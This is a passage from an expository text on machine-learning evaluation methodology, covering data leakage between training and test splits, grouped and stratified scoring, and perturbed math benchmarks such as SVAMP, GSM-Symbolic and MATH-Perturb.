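Qiu then kept all versions of each original question together and repeated the analysis. The predictions for single attempts hardly changed, but for scores that allow 16 attempts per problem, the estimated similarity between versions of a question fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Part of that drop may have occurred because the new pilot set was less varied, with 15 original questions instead of 35. Shared origins do not always distort a result, but Qiu had to redo the split to find that out.

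Copies made by a program are a more extreme case. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, worked with 149,195 Reddit posts and 113,081 altered copies. To enlarge the smaller categories, a program made the copies by replacing words with synonyms or dropping words at random. Under a random split, a search for near-duplicates flagged 29.1% of the test records, but 50.2% had a relative in the training data (their original, a copy of them or another copy of the same original). Of the records the search did not flag, 30.0% had such a relative. A word-based filter would have left these in the test set because the program had changed too many of their words.

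Boulila and colleagues therefore assigned each original post to one side of the split, kept its copies on the same side, and then removed all copies from the test set. Nobody had recorded which post each copy came from, so they treated the most similar post in the same category as its source, and some of these matches may be wrong. They did not train on the random split to measure how much it would have inflated scores. They cite a related study of mental-health posts in which the main score fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 when the researchers kept all pieces of each post on the same side. Those researchers also stopped adding duplicates to the test set, which may account for some of the fall.

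When items have no known origin, researchers can group them by similarity. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) did this in *Refnd* for 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, but the method works with any measure of similarity. It links every pair of items whose similarity is above a chosen threshold, then keeps all items that are connected, directly or through others, on the same side of the split. If problem 1 resembles problem 2, problem 2 resembles problem 3, and so on, the method can put problems that have nothing in common in the same group. In a dense dataset, one group may contain almost every item, which leaves no useful split.

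Lavertu and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting large groups into tightly linked clusters and assigning each cluster to the training or test set. They then delete every training item that still has a link to a test item. This shrinks the training set, so they cut the random split's training set to the same size before comparing the two splits. For a small neural network, the correlation between peptides' predicted and true strength against bacteria fell from 0.664 on the random split to 0.505 on the grouped one. For a simpler linear model, it fell from 0.599 to 0.516. The network's advantage over the linear model disappeared, which suggests that the advantage had come from recognizing relatives of the training peptides.

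When choosing the unit, it helps to consider what a future user's items will have in common with the training data. A new database question will mention the same tables, so a test of new queries should use tables that appear in training. A new post will not be a rewording of one in the training data, so reworded copies should stay on the same side of the split as their originals. Larger groups remove more kinds of reuse but leave fewer groups to divide between training and test.

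### When few groups remain

Ban, Zhu and colleagues (2027), in *FormStruct-Bench*, test whether models can recover the structure of forms such as tax or visa applications. They generated 100 filled-in versions of each of 70 blank forms and assigned whole forms to the three sets, with 49 for training, 10 for validation and 11 for testing. Because the 1,100 test items come from only 11 forms, moving a single form changes its subject area's share of the test set by 9 percentage points. Government and immigration forms make up 27% of the training forms and business forms 16%, but the test set contains neither. Finance forms make up 12% of the training forms and 36% of the test forms. The test forms have between four and six regions each, whereas the training forms have between one and eight. Ban and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the areas and layouts the test set covers.

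A split can leave out the skill a benchmark was built to test. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) presents 400 questions about company data, some of them ambiguous. For example, "revenue" might match two definitions in the database, and the right response is to ask which one the user means. Lee kept each family of questions, including paraphrases, in a single set. The 16 ambiguous test questions came from two families, both of which used terms with no definition. Every family with two competing definitions went to the other sets, so the test never exercised the main method Lee's system uses to detect ambiguity.

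A score is also less certain than the number of questions suggests when the questions come from only a few families. The full test set had 80 questions from 10 families, and Lee's system beat a larger model by 23.7 points. Treating the questions as independent gives a 95% interval for this lead of 11 to 38 points. When Lee resampled whole families, the interval was −13 to 56. With only 10 families, even the second interval is unreliable, but it shows that the first is too narrow.

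Qiu gives a formula for this effect. If each group contributes m problems, the standard deviation of the score grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

compared with the same number of unrelated problems. Here ρ is the share of the variation in success that lies between groups. It is 0 if problems from one group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if a model always does equally well on all problems in a group. In Qiu's experiments with a small math model on GSM-Symbolic, ρ was 0.74. Ten problems from each of 10 fill-in texts then give a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8, which makes the 100 problems worth about 13 unrelated ones. The measured effect was larger still. The standard deviation was 9.2 points with 10 texts and 2.7 points with 100, partly because a sample of 100 texts used up much of the available pool and so varied unusually little.

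With the same ρ, generating 10 problems per text instead of 5 lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. Grouping raises the standard deviation much less when the items in a group are only weakly correlated. For programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from, Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.04, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation by a quarter.

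Groups of very unequal size cause a different problem. In WikiSQL, one pattern covers more than half of the questions. If that pattern goes into the test data, most of the test is one kind of query and less than half of the data remains for training. If it goes into training, the test leaves out the most common kind of query. Among the Reddit posts, the schizophrenia category had 35,000 records but only 500 originals, so it contributed 75 posts to the test set, compared with 3,500 records under the random split.

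Researchers can recover some coverage by repeating the split. Keysers and colleagues made several MCD splits with different random choices. For their four smallest datasets, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues provide folds that keep all questions with the same query together, so each query is tested once. Ban and colleagues could do the same with their 70 forms, which would put government and business forms in the test set too. But repetition cannot create new groups. The Restaurants dataset has 378 questions but only 23 distinct queries, so even full cross-validation tests a solver on no more than 23 queries.

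## Sorting an existing test set by its overlap with training

Using a regrouped split means retraining every solver, which is expensive and often impossible for outsiders. Stratified scoring is cheaper because it keeps the existing split. Researchers compare each test item with the training data, group the items by what they share with it, and report a score for each group. From the solver, they need only its answers to the test items, which its developers can supply.

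However, the groups contain different items, and the items that overlap with training may be easier for other reasons, so the gap between two groups can be much larger than the effect of overlap.

### Labeling the questions

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, applied the method to factual questions asked without a text containing the answer. They studied Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which consist of search-engine queries, and TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia websites. All three datasets had random splits and no exact duplicate questions.

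A program checked for answer overlap by looking for each test answer among the training answers, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation, articles and spacing. If a question had several accepted answers, one match counted as overlap. This makes overlap more likely in TriviaQA, which averages 13.7 accepted answers per question, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions.

Question overlap was harder to detect because a program could miss paraphrases or match questions that only look alike, so Lewis and colleagues had people check 1,000 random test questions from each dataset. For each question, a program listed up to 50 training questions with similar answers, and three expert annotators looked for semantic duplicates, which ask the same thing in different words. When two annotators labeled the same 100 questions, they agreed on 93%.

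| Dataset | Test questions | Answer occurs in training | Question has a duplicate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

Most duplicates were close, and in a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. In one close pair, both questions were about who played Pink in *The Wall*, but one included the band's name and the other the word "movie". Some matches were looser, such as a WebQuestions pair in which annotators matched a question about when the Mets last won the World Series with one about when they won the pennant.

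### Scores by group

Lewis and colleagues scored three groups separately: repeated questions, new questions whose answer occurs in training, and questions whose answer does not occur there. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions:

| Solver | All | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
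| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbor, embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbor, words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

Fusion-in-Decoder, RAG and DPR search Wikipedia for relevant passages before they answer. The language models T5-11B and BART answer without looking anything up. BART solved about two thirds of the repeated questions and almost none of the questions with new answers. Repeated questions made up about a third of the test. Multiplying each group's score by its size shows that they accounted for more than four fifths of BART's correct answers and a little under half of Fusion-in-Decoder's.

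Solvers also differ within these groups in ways that the overall scores don't show. The three solvers that search Wikipedia are within 2 points of one another on repeated questions, which is less than the standard error of about 2.5 points. On questions with new answers, Fusion-in-Decoder leads DPR by 15 points. T5-11B scored highest on repeated questions but solved only 9.4% of those with new answers. Its developers had also trained it on the development data, which Lewis and colleagues left out of their overlap check, so a few of the questions counted as new may have overlapped with its training data.

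Other language tasks have the same kind of overlap. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) reports that training data leaked into the test sets of several public datasets, including some for finding names in text and identifying relations between things.

### Answering by looking up a training question

The last two solvers in the table are nearest-neighbor baselines, which find the training question most similar to the test question and return its answer. One compares words, giving more weight to rare ones, and needs no training. The other compares embeddings from DPR's search component. Both can return only answers that appear in the training data, so they score zero on questions with new answers.

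The embedding baseline did about as well as BART overall, with 26.7% against 26.5% on Natural Questions, 28.9% against 26.7% on TriviaQA, and 26.4% against 27.4% on WebQuestions. On the repeated questions in TriviaQA and WebQuestions, it also beat DPR, a much more complex system.

These results show what score lookup alone can reach on a test. They don't prove that BART works by lookup, since two solvers can reach the same score in different ways. But BART's 26.5% on Natural Questions is no evidence of any further ability if copying answers from similar questions scores just as high. Fusion-in-Decoder scores 51.4%, and 34.5% on new answers, both well above what lookup can achieve.

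### Why the gap is not the effect of overlap

Lewis and colleagues noted that common answers, such as countries, numbers and public figures, would be rarer among the questions with no answer overlap. In their random samples, the overlapping answers include India and David Bowie, while the non-overlapping answers include Hermann Ebbinghaus and "1,020 – 1,080 kg". A model may find a question about David Bowie easier than one about Hermann Ebbinghaus even if the training set mentioned neither, because it can search Wikipedia or learned more about Bowie in pre-training.

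In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu and colleagues (2021) followed up by asking what makes new questions hard. They separated questions that combine familiar parts in new ways from questions about unfamiliar people, places or things.

Isolating the effect of overlap requires scoring the same items with and without their relatives in the training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) defines one such comparison, counterfactual memorization, as the average score on an item among models trained on it, minus the average among models trained without it. Calculating this exactly requires retraining for every item left out. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, calls this unfeasible and instead leaves out only the hardest 5% of the training items.

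The same idea splits the gap between groups into two parts. Let R be the score on repeated items, R′ the score the solver would get on those same items if their relatives were missing from training, and N the score on new items. Then

Gap = R − N = (R − R′) + (R′ − N)

The first part, R − R′, is the effect of overlap, and the second, R′ − N, is the difference in difficulty. Stratified scoring measures R and N but not R′. If repeated items make up a share s of the test, overlap raises the overall score by s × (R − R′), which is less than its effect on the repeated items alone.

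### Regrouping the same purchases

Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, measured both the gap between groups and the effect of regrouping on the same data. The task is to assign a product code to a short purchase description such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". Organizations buy the same things again and again, so in a random split of 343,484 California state purchases, 60.7% of the test descriptions also occurred in training. Gupta scored repeated and new descriptions separately, then put all purchases with the same description on one side of a new split and retrained the classifiers:

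| Classifier | Repeated text | New text | Gap | Random split | Grouped split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 56.0% | 31.9% | 24.1 | 45.9% | 40.8% | 5.1 |
| Nearest neighbor | 53.0% | 29.2% | 23.8 | 43.0% | 34.5% | 8.6 |
| DistilBERT | 54.0% | 29.6% | 24.4 | 43.8% | 40.4% | 3.4 |
| Centroid | 28.7% | 15.7% | 13.0 | 23.3% | 21.9% | 1.3 |

Naive Bayes treats each word as separate evidence for a code. The nearest-neighbor classifier copies the code of the most similar training description. DistilBERT is a small pre-trained language model. The centroid classifier compares a description with the average description for each code. Gupta calculated the drops from unrounded scores.

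Each classifier trained on at most 200,000 purchases, which contained the text of 58.2% of the test items. If repetition explained the whole gap for naive Bayes, regrouping should have lowered its overall score by 0.582 × 24.1, or 14 points. The score fell by only 5.1 points. Dividing each classifier's drop by 0.582 gives a rough estimate of R − R′, which is 9 points for naive Bayes, 15 for the nearest-neighbor classifier and 6 for DistilBERT. The three classifiers had almost the same gap, but the estimated effect of repetition was more than twice as large for the nearest-neighbor classifier as for DistilBERT.

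New descriptions in the random split are harder than the average description. DistilBERT got 29.6% of them right, compared with 40.4% on the grouped split, where every test description was new. If a description occurs ten times in the data, a random split will almost certainly put at least one copy in training, so the new descriptions are mostly rare ones, often for unusual purchases. The grouped split keeps all copies of a description on the same side, so its test set also includes common purchases.

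The estimates of R − R′ are probably too low. Grouping by identical text leaves near-copies in training, such as the same battery in a different pack size. It also makes the training data more varied, which helps the classifiers. Both effects keep the score on the grouped split higher than it would be if the training items related to each test item were removed and nothing else changed.

Exact repeats can also be hard to classify. Almost half of the California purchases have a description that appears with more than one product code, so a classifier that memorized every description would still get some wrong. This helps explain why the nearest-neighbor classifier scored only 53% on repeated text.

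### Comparing solvers on the same new items

Sorting can still show which of two solvers does better on new items, because both answer the same items. Gupta's second dataset covers Amazon purchases by Washington state agencies. On a random split, the nearest-neighbor classifier scored 87.5% and DistilBERT 87.1%. On only the test items with new descriptions, DistilBERT led 78.5% to 73.9%, and after regrouping and retraining it led 83.0% to 79.5%. In this case, sorting the test set identified the better classifier without retraining.

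Sorting the existing test set by overlap would have missed the difference in California, where DistilBERT led by only 0.4 points on new descriptions but by 5.9 on the grouped split. Its advantage must have been mainly on common purchases it had not seen, which almost never appear in a random split's test set.

The score on new items can also help predict how well a system will do in use, if most of the items it handles will also be new. Gupta sells a product that uses its classifier only when the customer has no earlier coded copy of a purchase. Reviewers at three organizations accepted 32.4% of 1,084 codes suggested by the classifier, close to the 31.9% that naive Bayes scored on new California descriptions. The match is weak evidence because the organizations used different product codes and their acceptance rates differed by up to about nine percentage points.

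### Using an untrained model to measure difficulty

Some researchers remove the overlapping items and report the score on the rest. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a model that judges whether a logical formula correctly translates a problem written in ordinary language. The training and test sets shared no identifiers, but 298 of the 950 test items had a problem text that also occurred in training. The model's AUROC, the chance that it rates a correct translation above an incorrect one, was 0.961 on all items and 0.955 on the 652 without repeated text. This difference tends to be smaller than the gap between repeated and new items, because both scores include the 652 new items.

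Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, added a check for differences in difficulty. In their benchmark, a model estimates how likely a biological hypothesis is to be true, given up to 16 earlier experimental results. The experiment that settles a test hypothesis sometimes appears among the earlier results in a training item. This overlap affected 0.6% of test items about how drugs change gene activity, 10.1% of those about genes that cancer cells need, and 53.2% of those about genetic variants and human traits.

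Igoe and colleagues compared models they had trained on the benchmark with models that had never trained on it, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. They measured the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Removing the overlapping items changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005. The untrained models also did better on the overlapping items, although they could not have learned them from this training set. On the genetic variants, removing these items changed the untrained models' scores more than it changed those of two of the three trained models. Igoe and colleagues concluded that the overlapping items were inherently easier and that most of the change came from removing easier items.

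The items about genes that cancer cells need were a small exception. The trained models had better Brier scores on the items that overlapped with training than on those that didn't, while the untrained models had worse ones. That pattern fits memorization, but it accounts for only about 0.004 of the Brier score on these items.

Subtracting an untrained model's gap from a trained model's gap gives an estimate of the effect of overlap:

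Effect of overlap ≈ (R − N for the trained model) − (R − N for the untrained model)

The estimate assumes that the same items would be hard for both models if there were no overlap. It works best when the untrained model is the trained model's starting point, as with Qwen3 in this study, because both then share the same pre-training. The overlapping genetic items may be "easier" partly because all the models had already been trained on text about those published findings.

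### When accuracy does not rise with overlap

A flat trend calls for as much caution as a gap. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical questions generated from chains of linked facts. Each link is a fact, such as that a certain drug may treat a certain disease. Training questions used chains of one to three links, and the 3,675 test questions used two to five. Kansal and Jha sorted the test questions by the longest run of links each one shared with any training question.

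Accuracy showed no clear trend as overlap increased. The model solved 82.0% of the questions that shared no links with training and 78.4% of those that shared three consecutive links. Kansal and Jha took this as evidence that the model had learned to combine facts instead of memorizing particular chains.

But the group with three shared links contains only 1.0% of the questions, or about 37, so its score has a standard error of nearly 7 points. An advantage of several points from overlap could easily go unnoticed. The groups also differ in more than overlap, since a question built from two links cannot share three. If the questions with more overlap were also harder, their difficulty could cancel out the advantage from overlap. Scoring the original model, before the medical training, on the same groups would help check this.

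In other data, performance does improve with overlap. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) compares neural networks trained on strings from different artificial languages. Across languages, the correlation between overlap and test error was −0.75 when the networks trained on 10 strings and −0.65 when they trained on 100. In one language, "a" and "aa" made up nearly 96% of a million test strings, and both were in the training data. But that language may also have been easier to learn, because its test set had only 10 distinct strings.

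When nearly every test item closely resembles a training item, the low-overlap group is often small. In *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026), a paper on generating quantum-computing programs, 8.5% of the 400 test items were exact copies of training items and 74.5% were variants of them. The paper repeats its main comparison on subsets of 100 test items, chosen by different definitions of overlap. Because the subsets were so small, the results showed only that overlap had inflated the measured difference by no more than about 12 points. Overlap could also have reduced the difference by about 10 points.

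## False cues that remain when overlap is low

A solver can rely on a spurious association, such as the link between "give" and subtraction in AllArith, even when no test problem resembles a training problem. Suppose two 30-word subtraction problems share only the word "gave". Their PairLex overlap is only about 0.9%, so the MAWPS program would readily select both. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a solver that subtracts whenever "gave" appears still picks the right operation for both.

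Keeping solution templates separate does not remove the cue either. A split could put a−b in the training data and (a+b)−c in the test data, and "give" would appear with subtraction in both. Varied wording may even strengthen the cue, since "give" is then one of the few words from which a solver can learn when to subtract.

To test whether a model relies on a false cue to choose an operation, researchers need problems in which the cue points to the wrong operation. They usually make these by editing existing problems, which raises lexical overlap with the originals.

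### Editing problems to change the operation

The 661 perturbed problems that Roy and Roth added to AllArith are a test of this kind. They first changed one operation in each solution, swapping addition and subtraction or multiplication and division. For example, they changed (10−2)/4 to (10+2)/4 and (10−2)×4. They never swapped addition and multiplication, because that might require more than a small edit to the story. They used only expressions with a value above 1.

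Crowd workers then saw the original problem beside the new expression and edited the text to fit, keeping all the numbers. Roy and Roth removed problems that did not fit the new expression or differed too much from the original. The perturbed problems alone form a dataset called Perturb.

Nearly every Perturb problem would score high on lexical overlap because AllArith contains the problem it was adapted from, but copying that problem's equation gives the wrong answer.

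Roy and Roth also measured how strongly single words predict operations. For each word w that occurs near a number, let p(o | w) be the share of those numbers to which the solution applies operation o. The entropy of the word is

H(w) = − the sum of p(o | w) × log p(o | w) over all operations o

A word's link to particular arithmetic operations can be measured by how evenly the word is spread across them. The value is 0 if the word always appears with one operation, and highest if it appears with all of them equally often. Roy and Roth averaged this value over all numbers and the words near them. The average was 0.34 for AllArith and 0.32 for Perturb, but 0.54 for Aggregate, which combines the two.

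Suppose, for example, that the verb "gave" occurs near 20 numbers in AllArith, always with subtraction, and near 20 in Perturb, always with addition. The entropy of the operations used with "gave" is 0 in each dataset but 1 bit in the combined data, where the two operations are equally common. So Perturb is about as biased as AllArith, and a solver trained on Perturb alone could learn its own false rules.

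Some of the increase may come from Aggregate's larger size. A word that occurs near only one number has an entropy of 0 whatever it means, and such words usually make up a smaller share of a larger dataset. Measuring a random sample of 831 Aggregate problems, the same number as in AllArith, would show how much of the increase remains.

### Training on AllArith, testing on Perturb

Roy and Roth trained four solvers on all of AllArith and tested them on Perturb. The first column repeats their cross-validated scores on AllArith:

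| Solver | AllArith | Perturb | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITDEP | 79.7% | 46.3% | 33.4 |
| LCA++ | 78.3% | 43.6% | 34.8 |
| KNOWLEDGE | 77.9% | 65.7% | 12.2 |
| Template matcher | 72.0% | 24.2% | 47.8 |

KNOWLEDGE ranked third of four solvers on AllArith, less than 2 points behind UNITDEP, but led by 19 points on Perturb. Someone choosing a solver by its cross-validated score would have picked UNITDEP, which solved fewer than half of the perturbed problems.

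A shortage of training data cannot explain these drops, because the solvers trained on all 831 AllArith problems, compared with about 665 in each round of cross-validation. But the edited problems may be harder in themselves, and Roy and Roth did not report Perturb scores for solvers trained on problems of the same kind. Greater difficulty could explain some of each drop, but it would not easily explain why KNOWLEDGE's score fell so much less than the others'.

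Roy and Roth conclude that KNOWLEDGE learns the right abstractions even from biased data. Much of its success comes from the hand-written rules they gave it and a starting list of about ten verbs for each class, such as giving or getting. KNOWLEDGE still had to learn which rule applies and which words refer to the same person, but not that the direction of a transfer matters.

Adding perturbed problems to the training data did not reliably teach the other solvers this. In one pair of problems, Adam has 70 marbles. He gives 27 to Sam in the first problem and receives 27 from Sam in the second. After training on AllArith, all four solvers solved the first problem, but only KNOWLEDGE solved the second. After training on Aggregate, the template matcher solved only the second, while LCA++ and UNITDEP still solved only the first. The template matcher may have exchanged one false rule for another,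 though this pair is only one example.

### Solving problems without the question

Another way to look for false cues is to remove information a solver should need. Patel and colleagues trained three neural networks on complete problems, then deleted the question from every test problem. In one of their stories, Jack had 8 pens, Mary had 5, and Jack gave Mary 3. Without the question, nobody can know whether the solution is 8−3, for Jack's pens, or 5+3, for Mary's.

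The best network, Graph2Tree, scored 88.7% on MAWPS with the questions and 77.7% without them. On ASDiv-A, the arithmetic part of ASDiv, it scored 82.2% with the questions and 64.4% without them. Always choosing the most common template would have scored 17.7% on MAWPS and 21.2% on ASDiv-A. These results show that the stories in these datasets usually suggest the question. A person could often guess the missing question too, so the results do not prove that the network fails to use the questions when it has them.

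Patel and colleagues also built a network that receives a problem's words without their order. It scored 77.9% on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A. They found that it usually based its equation on a single word. In a problem where John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, it focused on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the problem instead gave the total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, it focused on "every" again and wrongly multiplied 3 by 24.

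They then made SVAMP, a test set of 1,000 problems, by varying 100 ASDiv-A problems that need only one operation. They used nine kinds of variation in three groups:

- Changes to the question, such as asking about Mary's pens instead of Jack's.
- Changes to the reasoning, such as having Mary give the pens to Jack, or stating the unknown number and asking for one that was known.
- Changes that leave the answer alone, such as reordering the sentences or adding an irrelevant number.

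Problems with only the last kind of change test whether a solver reacts to details it should ignore. They don't count as perturbed problems here, because their answers stay the same.

After training on MAWPS and ASDiv-A together, Graph2Tree scored 43.8% on SVAMP, the highest of the three networks. It scored 30.8% with the questions removed, and the network that ignores word order scored 18.3%. Changed questions lowered Graph2Tree's accuracy most, and leaving out all problems with one raised it by 13.7 points. Leaving out problems that exchange a known and an unknown number lowered it by 10.2 points, probably because most of them look just like problems in ASDiv-A.

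### Does varied wording make a better test?

Patel and colleagues doubt that lexical diversity is a good measure of quality because of how SVAMP compares with ASDiv-A. SVAMP has a Corpus Lexicon Diversity of only 0.22, against 0.50 for ASDiv-A, yet the solvers performed much worse on SVAMP.

When Miao and colleagues introduced ASDiv, they argued for more diverse test problems. Earlier collections had a narrow range of either wording or problem types, so a high score on them was weak evidence that a solver could handle other problems. ASDiv has more varied wording and covers most of the problem types taught in elementary school. Miao and colleagues reported that it measures solvers' ability more accurately.

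Patel and colleagues themselves gave some support to this view. They chose ASDiv-A as their starting point partly because Graph2Tree scored 82% on MAWPS after training on ASDiv-A, but only 73% on ASDiv-A after training on MAWPS. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because MAWPS was also easier in cross-validation. Compared with its cross-validated scores, Graph2Tree lost about 7 points on MAWPS and 9 on ASDiv-A.

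The comparison between SVAMP and ASDiv-A is also flawed because the solvers had trained on other parts of ASDiv-A but on none of SVAMP. When Patel and colleagues added SVAMP problems to the training data, keeping all versions of a starting problem in the same fold, the best score rose to about 65%. SVAMP problems also often contain a number that isn't needed to solve them. Graph2Tree scored 78.3% on SVAMP and 93.3% on ASDiv-A for problems with only two numbers, but 25.4% and 59.0% for problems with three.

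SVAMP shows that a dataset full of near-copies can be hard if their equations differ, so Sundaram and colleagues accept lexical overlap, provided that it follows a principle. Corpus Lexicon Diversity does not check whether the equations differ.

Miao and colleagues guard against solvers that have already seen most of the test, and Patel and colleagues guard against solvers that react to single words. A benchmark can do both by collecting varied problems and adding an edited version of each.

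### New names and new numbers

Researchers have since tested large language models on edited problems. Changing a problem's numbers, changing its story and changing its solution method test different things, and a drop in performance on one kind of edit does not imply a drop on the others.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, gave each of 100 GSM8K questions 50 new sets of names and numbers, without changing the steps required. These are some of the scores at release:

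| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |

Changing only the names in the questions had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had been in the models' training data, and that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

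In the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to a statistical test that treated the score on the original questions as exact, even though a score of 87% on only 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner who solves one version of a question should solve every version, so variation between versions is evidence against reasoning. They conceded that the score drops they reported are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

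Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the original models again with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 models had a significant change in accuracy. They found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than those in the original questions. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, so a question containing 8 and 12 scores about 2, and one containing 80 and 120 scores about 4. When they controlled for this measure, half of the remaining changes were no longer significant.

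Arithmetic errors could explain part of the drop in Gemma2-9b-it's score from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic. The model got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic and considered it too accurate to matter, but errors add up over several steps. If a solution takes four calculations, the chance of at least one error rises from 4.3% to 6.6%, which could explain about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

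The prompt also mattered. Długosz and colleagues tried four other ways of presenting the worked examples that come before each question, two of which had the model write a short program. For five of the eight models, the change in accuracy was not significant with any of the four.

Changing the numbers in a math problem may still lower models' accuracy in languages other than English. MGSM-Pro, described on Mila's page for researcher Kosei Uemura, applies the GSM-Symbolic method to nine languages. Models lost a lot of accuracy on new numbers in many of the languages with little training text.

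### An extra statement in the story

Mirzadeh and colleagues got their largest drops in accuracy by adding a statement that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added statement is that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. At release, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% without such statements to 63.1% with them, and Phi-3-mini's fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra statement, usually did not help.

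"Smaller" seems to be a false cue like "give", triggering a subtraction. But the model may also have treated the small kiwis as relevant because a questioner would not normally mention them unless they mattered. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* is about this difference between school exercises and real situations.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun of a 2024 test that added irrelevant statements to questions. The rerun used GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original altered questions were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 questions. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged the added statements truly irrelevant in only 117 questions. On those, the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

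Newer models cannot explain the difference, because the rerun included the version of GPT-4o that was current when GSM-Symbolic came out. The difference came from the choice of questions. A test with 117 questions could miss a real loss of 2 or 3 points, but it is large enough to detect a loss of 30.

What counts as irrelevant is less clear. The check kept a statement about a discount on 50 or more items when the buyer wanted fewer, but rejected one that the items were on sale for €12 last month. A similar question from Mirzadeh and colleagues asks what Liam should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview used last year's prices, which is hard to defend as a reasonable reading. The check kept only about one statement in eight, so it may have removed some fair but difficult questions along with the ambiguous ones. A second check by another model kept 36% of the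 statements, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero.

### A new method of solution

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared small edits that keep a problem's solution method working with small edits that make it fail. Twelve doctoral students made both kinds of edit to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high school competitions. Every edit changed the answer.

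In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit next to one another is 1/12. In the version that requires a new method, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The middle person of the three must therefore speak second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the two conditions as equivalent and answered 1/12.

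These were some of the scores at release in February 2025:

| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B's scores show the effect of remembering problems. When problems were edited without changing the solution method, its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on those from MATH's training set but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test set. The larger models lost little or no accuracy on these edits, but all 18 models lost accuracy when the edits changed the method.

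Text similarity cannot separate the two kinds of edit. When Huang and colleagues searched for each edited problem's original by comparing embeddings, the original nearly always ranked first for both kinds.

Huang and colleagues intended the versions that require new methods to be harder, so the drop on them reflects added difficulty as well as false cues. They therefore read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorization, such as using the old method or assuming that an old condition still held. If the 40% rate held for all 60 of o1-mini's errors, memorization would account for 24 of them, or about 9 of the 16 points it lost. With a sample of 20, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 14 points.

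Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before the edited version. When the edit kept the same solution method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. When the edit changed the method, 57 of Claude's wrong answers became right and 27 of its right answers became wrong. For o1-mini, 24 answers changed in each direction. Huang and colleagues attributed the new errors to misleading examples, but o1-mini can give different answers to the same problem in separate runs. Running it twice without an example would have shown how many answers change by chance.

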